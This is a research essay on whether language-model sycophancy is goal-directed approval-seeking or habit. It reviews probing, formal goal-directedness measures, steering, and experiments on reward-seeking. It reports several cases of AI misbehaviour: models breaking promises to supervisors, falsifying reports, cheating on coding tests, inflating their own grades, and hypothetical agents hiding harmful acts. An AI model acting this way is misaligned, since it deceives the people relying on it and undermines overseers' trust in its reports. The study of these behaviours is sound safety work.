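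Gupta and colleagues looked for traces of the later behaviour in base models that hardly showed it. They took the prompts on which a post-trained model had given in or held firm, ran them through its base model, and tested whether the base model's activations separated the two groups. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the average AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.54 after they removed the suggestion from the prompt. For the five other cues they could compare, the average was 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. The suggested answer, which best fits the ordinary meaning of sycophancy, therefore left the clearest trace before post-training. But the directions that separated the groups in the base models were almost perpendicular to those in the post-trained models, with average cosines between 0.04 and 0.10 in four of the five families.

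A model can also represent something for a long time before its answers make use of it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with models' own answers about whether statements, including negated ones, were true. The probes could read the truth from every base model's activations almost perfectly, but several of those models gave answers that didn't reflect it. Post-training repaired those answers, mostly by changing how the model used information it already had. Sycophancy could have developed similarly, with pretraining supplying the representation of what the user wants to hear and post-training connecting it to the answer.

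## Whether sycophancy is goal-directed

When a model gives way to a user's objection, it may be following a learned rule, roughly "when the user objects, give way". Or it may have the user's approval as a goal, and give way because it predicts that doing so will win it. In ordinary conversations, both hypotheses predict the same transcripts. In the dinosaur exchange, for example, the model would apologise and change its answer in either case.

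The difference affects what the model would do in other situations. Cotra illustrates this with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, judging candidates only by a work trial. "Saints" want to help, "sycophants" want only to please the child, and "schemers" have their own plans, but all of them could do well in the trial. Similarly, a model trained on human ratings might score well because it pursues approval for its own sake. Cotra imagines a financial adviser model that puts clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens so it can quickly produce the cure. Punishing such a model afterwards might correct it, or might teach it to hide its behaviour.

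The rule "when the user objects, give way" would not lead a model to do any of this. According to Cotra, optimists think advanced models may act largely out of habit, or have goals that apply only in a particular context, and they find the comparison with job candidates too anthropomorphic.

Cotra's sycophants also differ from models that simply agree a lot. They would contradict a user who liked to be contradicted, and could score well on a sycophancy benchmark if they recognised the test.

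### Three tests and what they predict

Psychologists have a similar problem telling goal-directed actions from habits. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then feed it that food until it no longer wants any. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but carries on if it was pressing out of habit.

This suggests three tests for sycophancy:

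- **Consequences:** if disagreeing would win approval, does the model disagree?
- **Means:** if the model can't agree, does it find another way to please the user?
- **Costs:** does the model give up something else for approval, and give up more when more approval is at stake?

The last part of the costs test is necessary because a model can also lose something by following a rule. If it gives way every time, it will sometimes lose a lot, because the rule doesn't take losses into account.

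| Case | Prediction if the model follows the rule | Prediction if it pursues approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user objects and gives no reason. | It gives way. | It gives way. |
| The user objects, but has said that they value being contradicted. | It gives way. | It keeps its answer. |
| The user objects, but will never see the next answer. | It gives way. | It has no reason to give way. |
| The user objects, but is about to look the answer up. | It gives way. | It keeps an answer it is sure of. |
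| The model can't change its answer, but can comment on the user's essay. | It comments as usual. | It praises the essay more. |
| Giving way would cost the model points on a task. | It gives way, whatever the cost. | It gives way only if the approval is worth more than the points. |

It is easy to test a model with a user who values contradiction, but a positive result would be hard to interpret because such a user has more or less given an instruction. A model that follows instructions would keep its answer even if approval were not one of its goals. The test with an unseen answer avoids this problem only if the model believes that nobody will read its answer, and in an experiment somebody usually does.

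A negative result can also be misleading. A model that pursues approval but is bad at predicting what pleases people might agree with everyone and so look as if it were following the rule.

Some earlier findings fit both hypotheses, though they seem to support the rule. Some models gave up firmly held answers as readily as loosely held ones. A reflex would produce this pattern, but so could a model whose only goal was approval, since it would have no reason to keep a correct answer.

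### Formal accounts of goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the consequences test to define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

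0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this and wanted the cheese would go left.

The definition also gives a test for what an agent values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The equivalent test for a language model would be to stop approval from leading to anything else, such as reward in training, and see whether the model still responds to changes in what wins approval.

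It is less obvious which system the definition should apply to. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way, and say that the trained policy by itself is generally not an agent because it no longer changes.

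If we include the training process, sycophancy counts as goal-directed under both hypotheses, since training that rewarded contradiction would presumably have produced a model that contradicts users. But Cotra's worry is about the finished model, which has fixed weights but can still learn from a conversation that the consequences of agreeing have changed.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure based on how well a goal predicts behaviour. They compare the system with a hypothetical chooser that picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. With β = 0 it chooses at random, and with a very large β it almost always takes the best action. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

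maximum over β of the average of [log p_β(action taken) − log(1/n)]

where p_β is the probability that the chooser gives to the action the system actually took. The score is 0 for random behaviour and at most log n. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

Suppose a model agrees with 90% of users, and every user in the test likes agreement. Measured against the goal of winning approval, it scores 0.37 whether it agrees out of habit or in order to please. Now suppose half of the users prefer contradiction and the model knows which ones. If it still agrees with 90% of both groups, its score falls to 0, because knowing what each user likes no longer helps to predict what it does. If it gives 90% of users the reply they prefer, it still scores 0.37. The measure can therefore distinguish habit from a goal of pleasing, but only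 on data where agreeing with users doesn't always please them.

The result also depends on which goal the researcher chooses to test. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so a model that always agreed would get the maximum score for agreement. They also prove that if a system's actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. So if replies could affect reward only through approval, a model that sought approval purely to get reward would score at least as high for approval as for reward.

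Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with the problem that a system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its abilities − random performance)

They tested eight models on tasks with virtual blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The models could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building something than when its only task was to estimate a block's height, and most built worse towers than their abilities allowed. Prompting one of the models to "really go for it" only partly closed the gap.

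These experiments measured effort towards a goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues say that the experiments don't cover goals a model might have acquired in training. A desire for approval would be a goal of this kind.

Their formula could still be adapted. Researchers could first ask a model which of two replies a particular user would prefer, then check whether it gives that reply. If random replies would please 50% of users, replies based on the model's predictions would please 90%, and the model's own replies please 70%, it scores 0.5. But if 70% of users like agreement, a model that always agrees also scores 0.5. Researchers would therefore need to follow up a middling score with a test in which the users' preferences change.

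### Is there a fact to find?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in describing a system as having goals when doing so helps predict its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues based their measure on this idea, called the intentional stance. The rival view is that a goal is part of a system's inner structure, such as a representation of a desired outcome that causes the behaviour.

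*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks at both behaviour and internal representations. It argues that this is needed because good behaviour is becoming weaker evidence of good goals, since a model with bad goals may behave well because that is useful to it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both approaches and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

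A sceptic could go further and deny that the two hypotheses about sycophancy really differ. The sceptic could start with the rule "when the user objects, give way" and add an exception for each case in the table of predictions, such as when the user values contradiction or will never see the answer. With enough exceptions, the rule would produce the same behaviour as pursuing approval in every case anyone had thought of.

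This is a good reason not to expect a sharp boundary, but the hypotheses still differ in what they predict about new cases. Someone who thinks that a model pursues approval can predict what it will do in a situation nobody has listed, while someone who describes it by a rule with six exceptions can't, and may have to add a seventh afterwards. If predictions based on the pursuit of approval keep turning out correct, that hypothesis is the better description even by Dennett's standard.

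A model may also be goal-directed in some situations and not in others. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model could rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but, in tasks that resemble its training, reason explicitly about what earns reward.

### Why steering doesn't decide between them

Let a be how strongly a model represents "this user wants agreement", on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that follows a rule might give way whenever

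a > 0.5

A model that pursues approval might give way whenever

aV − c > 0

where V is how much approval matters to it and c is what it loses by giving up its answer. Let V be 2 and c be 1, and suppose that a user's objection raises a to 0.8. Both models give way. If a steering vector lowers a to 0.3, both keep their answers, because 0.3 is below 0.5 and 2 × 0.3 − 1 is negative.

Steering a can't distinguish these models, because with these numbers they give way at the same values of a. Only the model that pursues approval responds to V and c, since the rule doesn't include them. If c rose to 1.8 while a stayed at 0.8, that model would keep its answer, but the model that follows the rule would still give way.

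Most sycophancy vectors come from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing replies, so they may act on the decision to agree, after the model has finished any weighing of outcomes, and not on its representation of what the user wants. The role vectors are no more informative, since making a model more like a sceptic could either weaken a reflex or change what the model is trying to achieve.

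### A network with a steerable goal

Successful steering also doesn't show that a model has no goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned by reinforcement learning to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Predictions of where it would go based on three measures of distance were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

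About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

They could also redirect the network by hand. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese from the activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The same asymmetry often appeared in the sycophancy experiments.

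If the network was pursuing the cheese, then a behaviour can be goal-directed even though a vector can reduce it. The network does reach the cheese in mazes it has never seen, which is a simple form of finding new means to a goal. But the straight-line distance to the cheese affected its choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for walking distance. That looks more like a response to seeing cheese nearby than like a plan. They describe the network as having several goals that depend on context, which seems fair, although a sceptic could call these reflexes combined with an ability to navigate mazes.

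Even if the network had a goal, the edits probably didn't remove it. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese. This is like lowering a in the example above, which leaves the model still valuing approval but no longer expecting agreement to win it. The edits redirected the network less reliably than moving the real cheese did, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

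### Experiments on reward and approval

The best recent evidence is about whether models pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. Their definition applies the consequences test to a grader instead of a user.

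Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants isn't a reliable test of whether its sycophancy is goal-directed. OpenAI describes a case in which a user asked for an odd number, but the model answered 4 after reading in the prompt that the grader rewarded even numbers. In other cases, models did what the user asked because they treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented articles, memos and textbooks. An earlier experiment had used documents of this kind to tell a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. The new study trained two copies of each model, with the preferences reversed in the second copy. In one copy, for example, the documents said that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users dislike it. The measure is

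gap = (rate of the style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (rate when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to include an opposing party. Otherwise, a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and it could then be trying to please either.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

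| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, whereas a fixed rule such as "always finish the task" would have produced similar rates in both conditions. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its preferences among users, leadership and European law changed much less.

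Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. On short programming problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the models seem to have picked up something more general than a few tricks.

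This is good evidence that some models adjust their behaviour to what they expect to earn reward, at least on short coding tasks. It is much weaker evidence about sycophancy, because none of these tests measured agreement with a mistaken user. The late o3 checkpoint also tended to follow the grader when users wanted something else. A model like that would flatter users only as far as it expected flattery to earn reward. The o3 results come from one training run, and the definition deliberately doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some further purpose.

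Other evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI also found that as o3's capabilities training went on, models reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen. The researchers call such reasoning broadly useful and not harmful in itself. They repeat this point in the discussion around *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical online post that rereads their transcripts. Thinking about the grader may just be a way to work out what an oddly worded question means.

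*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B graded their own work. When the grades determined their reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially on summaries. The inflation was smaller when the grades didn't affect the reward. This shows which behaviour training selects for, but a model could have learned the rule "give yourself a high grade" without pursuing a goal.

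*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* provides the closest result for the means test. Models trained to seek approval in simple settings sometimes went on to obtain reward in more strategic ways.

### A steering experiment that would bear on the question

Højmark and colleagues mention one steering result that comes closer to showing goal-directed behaviour. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. So its high scores depended partly on that representation. But steering could have the same effect on a model that only followed a set of rules triggered by signs of grading.

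A better experiment would steer how much approval matters to the model (V in the example above) and test the steered model on users with opposite preferences. Researchers could use invented documents to teach the model that one group of users likes agreement and another likes contradiction, rather than stating this in the prompt. To find a direction for V, they could compare tasks that involve no disagreement but differ in how much approval matters, such as writing a poem the user will rate and writing one nobody will read.

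The table gives made-up results for a model that pursues approval, on questions where it has no firm view of its own.

| Steering | Agrees with users who like agreement | Agrees with users who like contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| An ordinary vector against sycophancy | 50% | 5% |
| A vector that makes approval matter less | 50% | 50% |

The rise from 20% to 50% would be the key result, because a model that was contradicting people to please them should do so less often if approval matters less. A vector that simply discourages agreement would lower both rates. A model that follows the rule should treat the two groups alike even before steering.

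Researchers could also use an ordinary sycophancy vector to test whether a model finds another way to win approval. They would suppress agreement and see whether the model starts to praise the user more. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B away from agreeing with correct claims, the amount of praise hardly changed. The model didn't seem to be making up for lost approval, but this is weak evidence, because the questions were simple factual ones and may have given the model no sign that it had displeased anyone.

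Researchers would need to check either experiment on models whose motives are known. They could train one copy of a model only to give way to objections, and another to please users in many different ways. If steering couldn't distinguish the two copies, its results on an ordinary model wouldn't show whether that model's sycophancy is goal-directed. The second copy might be difficult to make. Højmark and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please users, but on three of their four tests it still sided slightly with the grader.
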